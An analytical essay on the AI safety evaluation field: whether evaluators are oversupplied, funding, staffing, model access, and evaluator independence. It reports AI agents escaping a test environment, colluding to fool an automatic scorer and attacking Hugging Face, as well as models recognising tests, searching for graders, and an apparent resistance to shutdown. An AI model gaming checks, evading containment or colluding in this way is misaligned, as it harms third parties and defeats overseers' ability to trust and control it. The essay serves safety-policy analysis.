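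Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that lawmakers know too little about AI for any scientific finding to persuade them on its own, so no test result will replace advocacy. Jim Babcock replied that evaluations are also for experts, who need to understand the current situation. That is a fair reply, but experts must still act on what they learn.

Supporters of the premise rarely address the fact that mitigation research also goes to waste if nobody uses it. A new training method or monitoring system lowers risk only when a developer adopts it, and a company that ignores a worrying test result may ignore an expensive safeguard too. If developers use only one in five results of either kind, both weights in the model drop to a fifth of their value and the threshold for oversupply stays at a quarter. To support the case for oversupply, critics would have to show that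 developers ignore evaluations more often than they ignore mitigation research, but nobody seems to have counted how often either happens.

Evaluations can also be useful without leading to a safeguard, by helping mitigation researchers choose what to work on. Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* treats AI safety as a problem of dividing scarce people and money among threats. Evaluations first show that a threat is possible, then measure how often the behaviour occurs. Funders and researchers can combine that frequency with the harm the behaviour would do to judge how severe the threat is and how much effort it deserves. In the model's terms, a good test can make all 400 mitigation researchers more productive. If it moved 40 of them from a minor threat to a major one, it could be worth more than having the evaluator who wrote it work on mitigation instead.

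By the same reasoning, bad evaluations are harmful. Mayne was responding to AISI's critique of tests for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. If such a test can't distinguish scheming from following instructions, it will draw money and researchers towards a problem that may be smaller than it looks.

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in 2025 about an experiment that had appeared to show models resisting shutdown so that they could finish some maths problems. A colleague of Nanda's read the models' written reasoning and found that they were confused about which instruction took priority. When he told them that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. Researchers who trusted the original result might have spent months trying to remove a supposed desire for self-preservation,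 when a clearer instruction was enough. The check took few resources, and Nanda thought people outside the big companies could have done it.

### Whether evaluators could do mitigation research

Some evaluators clearly could work on mitigation instead. *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* gives technical safety research as the most likely next step for its writer, who had already had some success at it. The possible topics it names are getting models to report what they know (the problem that Alice abandoned in Wentworth's story) and training models to avoid rare but disastrous failures. For someone like this, an extra year spent on evaluations does mean one year less spent on mitigation.

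Junior evaluators, by contrast, would probably struggle to find a post if they switched fields. In late 2025 the mentoring programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described much the same surplus of juniors and shortage of mentors that Hobbhahn had seen in 2023. Organisations mostly hired people who needed little supervision, even when they had money to hire more people.

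If each senior researcher can supervise four juniors, moving one senior evaluator to mitigation could open five posts there and close five in evaluations, while moving a junior would open none. Critics of evaluations should therefore care much more about who leads the teams than about how many people are in them. Several leaders did come from alignment research, including Barnes, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, so the premise that evaluations drew researchers away from such work is strongest for this small group.

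The same interviews suggest that some mitigation jobs are closed to most evaluators. AI companies separate research on new safety methods from building those methods into products. The product work requires senior engineers who can, for example, reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding. Companies usually fill these jobs from their own engineering staff. According to MATS, outsiders have a better chance of getting safety research roles, and expertise in evaluating language models can help them. Evaluations work may therefore help some people move into mitigation.

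Surveys of employers are biased, though, because they show which skills existing organisations want for their current plans. If the whole field had drifted towards easy problems, its hiring managers would still report strong demand for people to work on them. The MATS interviews are good evidence about who could get a mitigation job now, but much weaker evidence about how the field should divide its researchers.

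Many evaluators, such as virologists who write questions about pathogens, would never have been candidates for alignment research. But security engineers could move to protecting models from theft, so whether evaluations are oversupplied depends on which kind of mitigation is short of people.

Critics can cite a LessWrong analysis of Open Philanthropy's spending, which found that its technical safety grants, excluding those for evaluations, fell by about 80% between 2022 and 2024. An Open Philanthropy employee cautioned that the 2024 figures were incomplete, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants had not yet been published. The missing grants could make the fall considerably smaller, but are unlikely to account for all of it.

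The fall may not be due to money moving to evaluations. Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, has said it was slow to act on the growing value of technical safety work and was having to catch up. It also regards AI safety as a whole as underfunded. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for its AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. Recruiters have reason to stress the need for staff, but if the account is right, evaluations and mitigation compete more for the time of the few people who assess proposals than for money. A large request for agent benchmarks could take up a lot of that time.

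### The 2026 dispute over who works on alignment

In *PSA*, a short LessWrong post published on 12 June 2026, Chi Nguyen and peterbarnett wrote that almost nobody was working on alignment, by which they meant making sure that superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, shares human values or follows human instructions. They listed only the Alignment Research Center (ARC), parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered academics and independent researchers, and probably a new organisation called Sequent. They classed capability evaluations as indirect work, along with control, policy, risk assessment and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

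The authors soon called the post's original title "unnecessarily provocative" and changed it to specify that almost nobody was *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment. They said they had written it quickly, after talking to someone who assumed that much of the safety community did this work. They also said they were neutral on whether the situation was bad, were not confident about where to draw the line, and did not work on alignment themselves.

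The most substantial reply to *PSA* appears to be by Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, since another commenter credits him with the argument. He estimated that a few hundred people do what he would call direct alignment work, "fewer than you might think but still far from 'almost nobody.'" He counted people who study how to supervise AI systems on tasks that humans struggle to check, how training generalises to new situations, and how models work internally. He also counted behavioural red-teaming, which Apollo Research would class as evaluation.

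Christiano also defended measurement. He said he might suggest building "model organisms" of misalignment, models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault, as the best way to work on alignment. He thought it very plausible that better scientific understanding and better measurement tools were most of what mattered. On this view, moving an evaluator who studies deception into work on training methods could slow progress on alignment. His defence applies much more to alignment evaluations than to tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. He also agreed that it was reasonable to distinguish detecting misalignment from trying to make models more aligned.

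He conceded part of the original complaint. He thought machine-learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community were underrating methods that would still work however capable AI became. More incremental methods might fail if AI capabilities increased very rapidly.

Other commenters defended the narrower definition. They argued that researchers may learn little about superintelligent models from techniques for current ones, because researchers who need results now will choose techniques that depend on the model being weak. If that is right, most mitigation research has the same defect as evaluations. Even if every evaluator moved to safety filters, control and the training of current models, this would barely reduce the shortage that Nguyen and peterbarnett described.

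The model of oversupply depends heavily on how alignment work is defined. If 300 people do direct alignment work, taking the lower end of "a few hundred", then 100 evaluators are too many only if evaluations matter less than a third as much as alignment. If only 30 people qualify, a figure invented here to reflect the post's short list, then evaluations are oversupplied unless they matter more than three times as much as alignment. Someone who counts only superintelligence research will almost inevitably conclude that evaluations, like nearly every other area of AI safety, are crowded.

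### Who says that evaluations are crowded

Very few named people make the claim outright. The analyst of Open Philanthropy's grants came close, worrying that the heavy focus on evaluations would give people an excellent understanding of when dangerous AI emerges without preventing anyone from building it, but this criticism covered only one funder's grants in one year. Nguyen and peterbarnett declined to say that anyone was making a mistake. Coefficient Giving admitted that it was slow to fund technical safety work but did not single out evaluations as overfunded.

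In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, even though it still needed people. Both can be true, because other fields can need people more. Nanda helped to found the field and leads a team in it, so he was arguing against his own interest. No comparably prominent evaluator seems to have said the same about evaluations.

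Researchers may be reluctant to say publicly that their colleagues should change jobs, so the lack of such statements doesn't prove that nobody holds this view. But the critics who have spoken publicly want quite different changes, only some of which would put more people into mitigation. Wentworth wants highly skilled newcomers to work on the hardest alignment problems, Elmore wants campaigning, and Stein-Perlman wants companies to explain their results and improve their elicitation.

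Ngo's thread is the best-known criticism, but when a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about wasted grants, he replied that he was still in favour of people working on evaluations and of funding talented people to do so. He wanted to change how they did the research.

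## The claim that good evaluations are still scarce

Many people who run, fund or buy evaluations think the field lacks much of what it needs. They and the critics could both be right, because good tests can be scarce even if an additional researcher would reduce risk more by working on mitigation. "Scarce" also covers four different shortages, and hiring more evaluators would not fix all of them.

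| What is short | What the shortage looks like | Who could relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Good tests | No test exists for a risk, or models already get top marks on it | Researchers and subject experts, with funding |
| Skilled people | An evaluator has money for a post but can't fill it | Training programmes, and senior staff with time to supervise |
| Access to models | Testers can't see a model's reasoning or how the company uses it internally | AI companies, or a law that compels them |
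| Time and computing power | Testers have only days before a release, or reach a usage cap | AI companies, and funders in the case of computing power |

New researchers can help write tests, but however many join the field, they cannot make a company give outsiders access to its models or delay a release.

### The evals gap

Apollo Research makes the fullest case for scarcity in its essay *The Evals Gap* (November 2024). The title is Apollo's term for the gap between the evaluations that safety decisions need and those that exist. Apollo feared that policymakers and companies overestimated how many good evaluations they had and underestimated how long new ones take to build.

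Companies and lawmakers had already tied important decisions to test results, but some of the tests did not exist. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of models with "high impact capabilities". Nobody had yet specified what those capabilities were, so evaluators had to guess what to test. Anthropic was still working out the thresholds for its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, so it could not yet have a full set of tests for them.

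Apollo thought the tests that did exist covered few of the ways a model could cause harm, and called them spot checks. For example, a company might test whether its model can break into a web server and learn little about whether it could disable a power grid. Apollo reported a consensus on this among the developers, government institutes and academics it dealt with, but it had not interviewed them systematically, and people who work with Apollo may be more likely than others to share its concerns.

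Better coverage takes time because a small research team can spend several months building one suite of good tests. Apollo's example was SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. Developers used it as a rough guide to whether models could speed up AI research, until researchers found that many of the problems were unclear or impossible to solve. Correcting it required hiring many software engineers to check the problems by hand. Apollo estimated that running an evaluation is often only about 10% of the total effort and cost, so a funder who pays only for test runs leaves most of the work unfunded.

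Evaluators also have no principled way to measure how hard they tried to bring out an ability, so they can't put an upper limit on that ability. Apollo compared this to jailbreaking, tricking a model into answering harmful requests. Companies look for jailbreaks before they release a model, yet users have found new ones within hours or days of almost every recent release. A few evaluators with limited time face the same problem when they try to predict what thousands of users will get a model to do.

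Apollo expected the need for evaluations to grow as models improved. A more capable model can do more things, so testers have more to check. The tests also become harder to build, because a list of questions can't show what an agent would do over several hours with a web browser and other tools. Once a bad result can delay a product worth billions, its maker has more reason to challenge the test, perhaps in court.

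Apollo believed that more money, people and time could close the gap, but it did not measure the gap. The essay's chart included a line for the evaluations that safety requires, and one reader asked what that line represented. Without an answer, nobody can say whether the field needs twice as many tests or fifty times as many. Apollo's argument that the need will grow is more convincing than any claim about how far behind the field is now.

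### Funders and buyers

Anthropic had described a similar shortage earlier in 2024, when it offered to pay outside organisations to develop evaluations. It wrote in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* that "the demand is outpacing the supply" for high-quality, safety-relevant evaluations. This claim is about tests, not the number of people who build them, and Anthropic gave no figures for demand or supply.

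Anthropic said that building a strong test requires subject expertise as well as experience with coding and AI, a combination it had found very rare. Among other remedies, it proposed software that would let experts such as virologists build tests without writing code. It also wanted regular uplift trials with thousands of participants, but the Claude Opus 4 trial the following year had groups of 8–10.

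Anthropic's experience with existing tests is better evidence that good evaluations are scarce than its remark about supply. When a model scored high on a test for a dangerous ability, experts usually looked again and decided that the score was not enough to worry them. A field can have many tests but few that would justify an expensive decision.

Open Philanthropy funded agent benchmarks through a 2023 request for proposals, and in early 2025 it asked for more proposals. It expected to give each project $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. Applicants could propose harder tests of dangerous abilities, research on how to interpret and predict test results, or ways to give outsiders secure access to models.

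Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning tests so close to the real task that success is compelling evidence of danger. An easy biology exam doesn't meet that standard. If a model fails the exam, testers can be fairly confident that it won't help anyone make a weapon, but a pass is only weak evidence that it could, because making a weapon takes much more than passing an exam. Open Philanthropy thought that ruling in a risk would probably require tasks that take world-class experts days or longer.

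Benchmarks from the 2023 request had already proved useful. The British and American institutes had used some of them to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But the benchmarks were also becoming outdated quickly. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten humans in two of the five categories that Open Philanthropy cited.

All of these organisations had a stake in the question. Apollo runs evaluations, Open Philanthropy funds them, and Anthropic uses them to choose its safeguards. Their claims were also not independent of each other. Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, and AISI's Geoffrey Irving both commented on drafts of Open Philanthropy's call, which recommended Apollo's essay as useful reading. However, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy were offering to spend money to relieve the shortage, which makes them more believable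 than an organisation that cites a shortage to ask for funds.

### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Saturation had become a serious problem for cybersecurity evaluations by July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that many leading models scored highly on routine cyber tests, so the scores no longer showed which model was more dangerous. Cisco had built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Amin Karbasi, the company's chief AI scientist, said that if every model scores 95%, developers may be training on the test.

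According to CSIS, AISI found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. If the doubling time were four months, a test whose hardest task was eight times as long as any that models could complete would be outdated after three doublings, or about a year.

Replacing such a test can be expensive even before anyone starts building the new one. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that he would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1–2 million, and having more evaluators would do little to reduce that cost.

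Some existing tests also measure too little. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, said many evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world" (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). He said they don't check how often a model's code introduces security flaws, or how much its answers vary for the same kind of request. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it may benefit from this criticism, but both measurements are fairly ordinary, and more staff could add them.

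Even a new and well-designed test can also give a misleading result if the model recognises that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate of recognition at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some models searched for the grading program during a test and reasoned about what it would reward. Models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of the test, and less when researchers strengthened it.

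Anthropic's more recent 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 measures how often test awareness was linked to the model's choices, so the numbers don't form a single trend. They do show that some models recognize tests often enough to affect the results of alignment evaluations. This recognition matters less in tests of ability, unless the model deliberately performs badly.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators now need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, because an evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether a well-behaved model is safe or has noticed the test. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help the evaluator tell the difference.

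### Less time and too little access

Some evaluators told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap stopped them from running large evaluations. The tests also needed more and more computing power.

Some outside testers get no access before release, while others get more than 20 working days. In a month, a team can design tests for the particular model, find the mistakes in them and run them again, but a team with only a week has to rely on its existing tests, which are the most likely to be too easy for new models. Apollo estimates that a suite takes several months to build, so even a month is too short to create a new one.

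More staff would not solve these problems. If five testers already use up the cap on a shared connection, ten can't run more tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the windows are short and the connections limited because companies give access voluntarily.

METR's own access was improving. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR studied the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Smaller evaluators may have been losing access while METR, the best-known one, gained it, though Axios did not say how many testers had lost time.

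### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the models had done, and the researchers published their findings on 26 August.

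METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Part of the cause was that the benchmark unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given those tasks. SWE-bench had contained the same kind of error two years earlier, but that error only led to misleading scores, while this one contributed to an attack on another company. The incident supports Apollo's point about quality, since people have to check hundreds of difficult tasks to find the broken ones. It also shows that a test environment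 needs security engineers as well as test writers.

The investigation was short of time and staff. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling misaligned AI, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Reading them all would have meant about 72 per person per day, so the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

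More access also helped. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but then invited the team back twice, to answer questions about the data and to supply a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps. METR said the broader data greatly strengthened the report, which the same three people wrote. OpenAI could still remove non-public information from the published version, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the cuts it noted.

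The investigation did not cover earlier problems during training. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models still in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat weeks before the attack. Then too, they had received impossible tasks by accident. OpenAI noticed when the activity caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated their channel for coordinating.

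Outside evaluators usually test a nearly finished model shortly before its release, which would have been too late to prevent any of this. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Hobbhahn wrote after the attack, in a post that Axios quoted. Apollo Research made the same argument in September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) and asked for access equivalent to an employee's. An evaluator inside the company could see models earlier, and could also check whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

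By then, several companies had promised to admit such "embedded" evaluators. More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asked every frontier company to admit several evaluation organisations covering different risks and to let those organisations control what they publish. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

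OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. Access is therefore widening, but at different speeds in different companies.

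### Money without enough senior people

As access improves, a shortage of staff becomes a tighter limit. METR once said publicly that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity. By August 2026, Barnes said the main constraint was a shortage of people. She said METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of her interview with Business Insider. METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

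Barnes is recruiting, which gives her a reason to stress the shortage, but METR offers salaries of half a million dollars and still can't fill its posts, so it is probably short of suitable candidates. The salary also suggests that METR wants experienced people, since few employers pay recent graduates that much.

Computing can cost more than salaries. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, in the Hugging Face investigation. Even if all three investigators had worked full time for the four weeks from their first visit to publication, the credits would come to about $6,700 per person per working day, or three times METR's top salary. An evaluator with plenty of staff but no computing budget could not have done the same work.

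Proposals for outside auditing would need many more people. A bill in Massachusetts would give independent verification organisations early access to models and the power to question companies. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff such organisations, and that training more could take longer than many expect.

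Demands that evaluators be independent shrink the pool of candidates. Curi found a robust group of organisations already doing safety testing and benchmarking, but some White House officials and AI executives thought they were too close to the leading companies. Critics also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded and staffed much of AI safety. Defenders reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to testing its models. A law that excluded everyone with such links would rule out many of the most experienced candidates.

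Late-2025 interviews by MATS Research help explain why money alone doesn't fix this. Supervisors are scarce and a bad hire wastes their time, so employers rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, which makes it harder for capable outsiders to enter the field. AI tools may worsen the shortage. Interviewees said experienced engineers could spot badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accepted it, and employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

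These interviews covered AI safety as a whole, and expertise in evaluations came up only in passing. They are good evidence that experienced people are scarce, but they don't show that evaluators are scarcer than mitigation researchers.

### Whether scarcity means more people should join

Even a large new workforce would face the limits of testing behaviour. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that how much these limits matter depends on the risk. To assess misuse, evaluators have to be better than likely attackers at finding what a model can do. That is difficult, but more evaluators with better tools would make it more achievable, at least against amateurs. But a misaligned model acting on its own could use abilities that no human had found, and it might hide them during the test.

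Another hope is that evaluations will give early warning, because models should show weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones. The same paper points out that nothing guarantees this order. One improvement in training could produce both at once. Testing for precursors more often would help if the gap between the two were short, but not if there were no gap.

Readers of Apollo's essay raised similar doubts. One suspected that Apollo was assuming good evaluations must be possible because the world needs them. Another argued that proving a model will never be capable of something, whatever techniques people invent later, would require a nearly complete science of AI. Someone defending the essay conceded that strict guarantees were out of reach and said the aim was a forecast with a margin of error.

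Suppose a model can complete 40% of a set of dangerous tasks today. Evaluators are 95% confident, based on experience with earlier models, that better prompting and tools will raise this to between 45% and 70% within a year. If the company's danger threshold is 60%, it should treat the model as dangerous now, because the top of the range is above the threshold. The estimate doesn't prove what the model can ultimately do, but it gives the company a reasonable basis for a decision.

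Such forecasts are useful only if elicitation improves fairly regularly. A commenter who had just done a work trial at METR observed that nobody yet knew whether it did. If a new technique occasionally makes a model ten times as capable, the forecast range will be too wide to reassure anyone. The commenter thought researchers could find out by collecting more data, and that even a discouraging answer would be useful as a reason to develop AI more cautiously. This is a good argument for adding some evaluators to work on that question, but a weaker one for adding people to run more tests of the existing kind.

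The objection that access matters more than headcount was stronger before the autumn of 2026. Companies will need people to use the promised access if it arrives. If five frontier developers each took four people from each of three outside organisations, they would need 60 evaluators, compared with METR's total staff of 35. These numbers are illustrative, but the AI Evaluator Forum does ask in its letter for several organisations at every company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies give their findings little weight.

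Outsiders would also start at a disadvantage because, as Apollo Research concedes, developers know far more about their own training runs than a third party ever could. Apollo argues that outsiders can make up for this by specialising in how scheming develops and applying what they learn at one company to the next, though this would require many companies to give them access.

Few newcomers could fill these posts soon, because embedded evaluators have to understand how a frontier company trains its models, question its staff and judge the evidence without much supervision. Security engineers, biologists and statisticians could contribute to particular tests sooner. But for most of the 60 posts, evaluation teams would compete with mitigation teams for the same senior researchers.

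## Whether evaluations lead to mitigation and regulation or displace them

Competition for senior researchers matters less if good evaluations lead to better safeguards and stricter rules, and more if evaluations take their place. Evaluations displace safeguards and rules if these would have been stronger without the evaluations. People who would have campaigned for a law or built a safeguard may write tests instead, or officials may see a reassuring result and decide they can wait. Evaluations complement safeguards and rules if they make them possible or improve them, for example by showing a developer which safeguard to build. The same test can do both, since a result that leads a company to add a filter may also give legislators a reason not to regulate that company.

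The order of events is poor evidence either way. A company can publish a worrying result and a new safeguard on the same day after planning the safeguard for months. Evidence that evaluations lead to mitigation would be stronger if a developer treated two similar models differently because their scores differed. Crediting an outside evaluator with a decision also requires showing that the developer did not already know what the evaluator found. There would be evidence of displacement if a bill lost votes because lawmakers thought testing was enough, or if campaigners left advocacy to write benchmarks.

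### The argument that evaluations do harm

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, makes the broadest case that evaluations displace mitigation and regulation. The adviser thinks that evaluations should get no more money or attention, and that it might be right to stop the work altogether.

In its published reasoning, Apollo Research assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and action when an audit found something worrying. The adviser replies that no such regulation exists and that people who fear human extinction should be campaigning for it. The adviser thinks they have gone into evaluations instead, partly because this lets employees and funders work on the problem without talking about extinction in public. As evidence, the adviser searched the evaluators' websites for the word "extinction" and found no results for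 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), two for METR and one for Apollo. This is a crude measure, because an organisation can write about catastrophic risk or loss of control without using that word.

The adviser also objects that a company can currently carry on until somebody shows that its system is dangerous. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause extinction, and they disagree about how to make it safe, so the adviser thinks companies should have to prove that their research will not kill everyone. Outside testers can't provide that proof. AISI says that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to declare any system safe.

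One reader added that even accurate evaluations can mislead. An official who hears that a model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe may relax, but would worry more if they also knew how fast models are improving.

Anthropic has used evaluators' work to argue against a government restriction. In June 2026 the American government ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to two models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. None of them, it said, had found a "universal jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests. The company also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process.

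### Replies to the displacement argument

Several readers disputed the adviser's claim that there is no regulation at all, citing the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and laws in Texas and South Korea. One said evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed. The adviser's claim was wrong, but the laws mostly require developers to test their own models, and none of the American state laws lets an outside evaluator's finding stop a release.

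Others defended evaluations as preparation for stricter laws. Without tested methods, legislators could still create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the details. But that takes more political will, and the agency might become a slow, ineffective bureaucracy.

A commenter observed that in common-law countries an activity is usually legal until the legislature restricts it, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants a restriction, whether or not evaluators exist. The commenter agreed that companies should be far more cautious, and compared AI with American medicines, whose manufacturers didn't have to prove their products worked until after decades of weaker rules and a public disaster. This legal default explains why the burden currently falls on the public, but evaluators could still be helping to keep it there.

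Both sides could be right about legislation, because having evaluators ready to enforce a law could make it more likely to pass but also weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without evaluators there is a 20% chance of a strict law that removes 80% of the risk, for an expected reduction of 16%. With evaluators, the chance of a law rises to 30%, but legislators settle for a testing-based law that removes only 50% of the risk, so the expected reduction is 15%. If evaluators raised the chance to 40%, the expected reduction would be 20%. The two sides disagree about whether evaluators do more to get laws passed or to weaken them.

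The adviser does not name a bill that failed because testing seemed sufficient, or a campaigner who left campaigning for evaluations work. Such cases would be hard to find, because a campaign that nobody started leaves no record. The available evidence suggests that evaluations work supports regulation, since evaluators helped write the European code, and FAR.AI, which red-teams models, has lobbied for mandatory audits. It is more plausible that evaluations displace other work by competing for donations. The adviser suggests that donors fund ControlAI or similar campaigns instead, and one reader thought the money given to METR and Apollo would have been better spent at Palisade, an organisation that has reported on AI models resisting shutdown.

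### Evaluators' independence

If evaluators can't criticise the companies whose models they test, their results will do little to bring about safeguards or laws. The ControlAI adviser argues that companies control whether and when evaluators get access to a model, and what they can disclose. Barnes told an interviewer that METR's work up to then had not provided "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left METR without formal permission to alert anyone if it found something concerning. The adviser also reports hearing from insiders that evaluators would lose access if they spoke against companies. This is hard to check because the insiders are anonymous, but it is consistent with the companies' incentives.

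AISI's experience in 2026 shows that governments can restrict access too. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners after declining to submit it to AISI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*), though it had given the model to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Later that month, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

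The administration then dropped its request for companies not to share unreleased models with AISI, according to a Telegraph report from 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the government's wishes or for reasons of its own. Within five months, AISI had gone from being the only foreign government body with access to the first Mythos model to having no early access to its successor. It could not insist on access because, as The New York Times notes, it has no regulatory power.

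The adviser complains that evaluators use public and charitable money to do companies' testing for free. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gives this some support. The company chose to concentrate on biology and ran no chemical-weapons tests itself, relying on analysis by the British and American institutes. It also left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes sense because those tests involve state secrets. The agency's work saved Anthropic some testing, but its findings also helped the company develop safeguards.

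The adviser also worries that evaluators and developers are too close socially. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR's predecessor, and two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that also wants to help design more advanced AI. People who expect to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it. A commenter answered that financial regulators also hire from the firms they oversee, because few other people understand the work, and that critics should judge evaluators by what they do.

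A rule against owning shares can deal with conflicts of interest that come from investments, but no simple rule can remove friendships or hopes of a future job. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. He probably gave up a large gain, since the company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by mid-2026.

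In 2023, readers were already discussing another threat to independence. If governments required companies to get a certificate before releasing a model, and several evaluators competed to provide it, companies might choose the most lenient one. Some people thought this unlikely because companies cared about the risks and few groups did the work. Others thought a monopoly would be worse because competing teams develop better methods. They wanted to reward evaluators for finding faults.

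One proposal was to test evaluators by mixing deliberately flawed models in with real ones, without telling them which was which. That would be expensive, and somebody might release a flawed model by mistake. Another was to make evaluators pay a penalty if they missed a serious fault. Suppose stricter testing costs an evaluator an extra $2 million and cuts the chance of missing a fault from 10% to 2%. A $20 million penalty would be too small to make stricter testing profitable, because the expected saving would be only $1.6 million, but a $30 million penalty would raise the saving to $2.4 million. The proposer conceded that this would be useless against extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the penalty.

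The concern that evaluators will become lenient is more pressing now that companies have agreed with the White House to hire their own auditors, and two of the three proposals before Congress would rely on independent testing organisations. There is no good evidence yet that they have. Apollo gave some of the harshest advice on public record, about an early version of Claude Opus 4, while under contract to Anthropic.

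### Whether test results have held models back

The ControlAI adviser believed that nobody had ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model before deployment, and knew of no outside evaluation that had forced a company to do anything. Five decisions from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to these claims.

| Decision | Did an evaluation cause it? | Did an outside one? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Partly, but Anthropic had planned them in advance | Outsiders contributed to the evidence |
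| Further training of an early Opus 4, 2025 | Yes | Apollo found the problem, but so had Anthropic |
| Biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Partly, as a precaution | Outsiders improved the safeguards |
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Probably not |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Yes, a finding by Amazon researchers |

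#### Claude Opus 4

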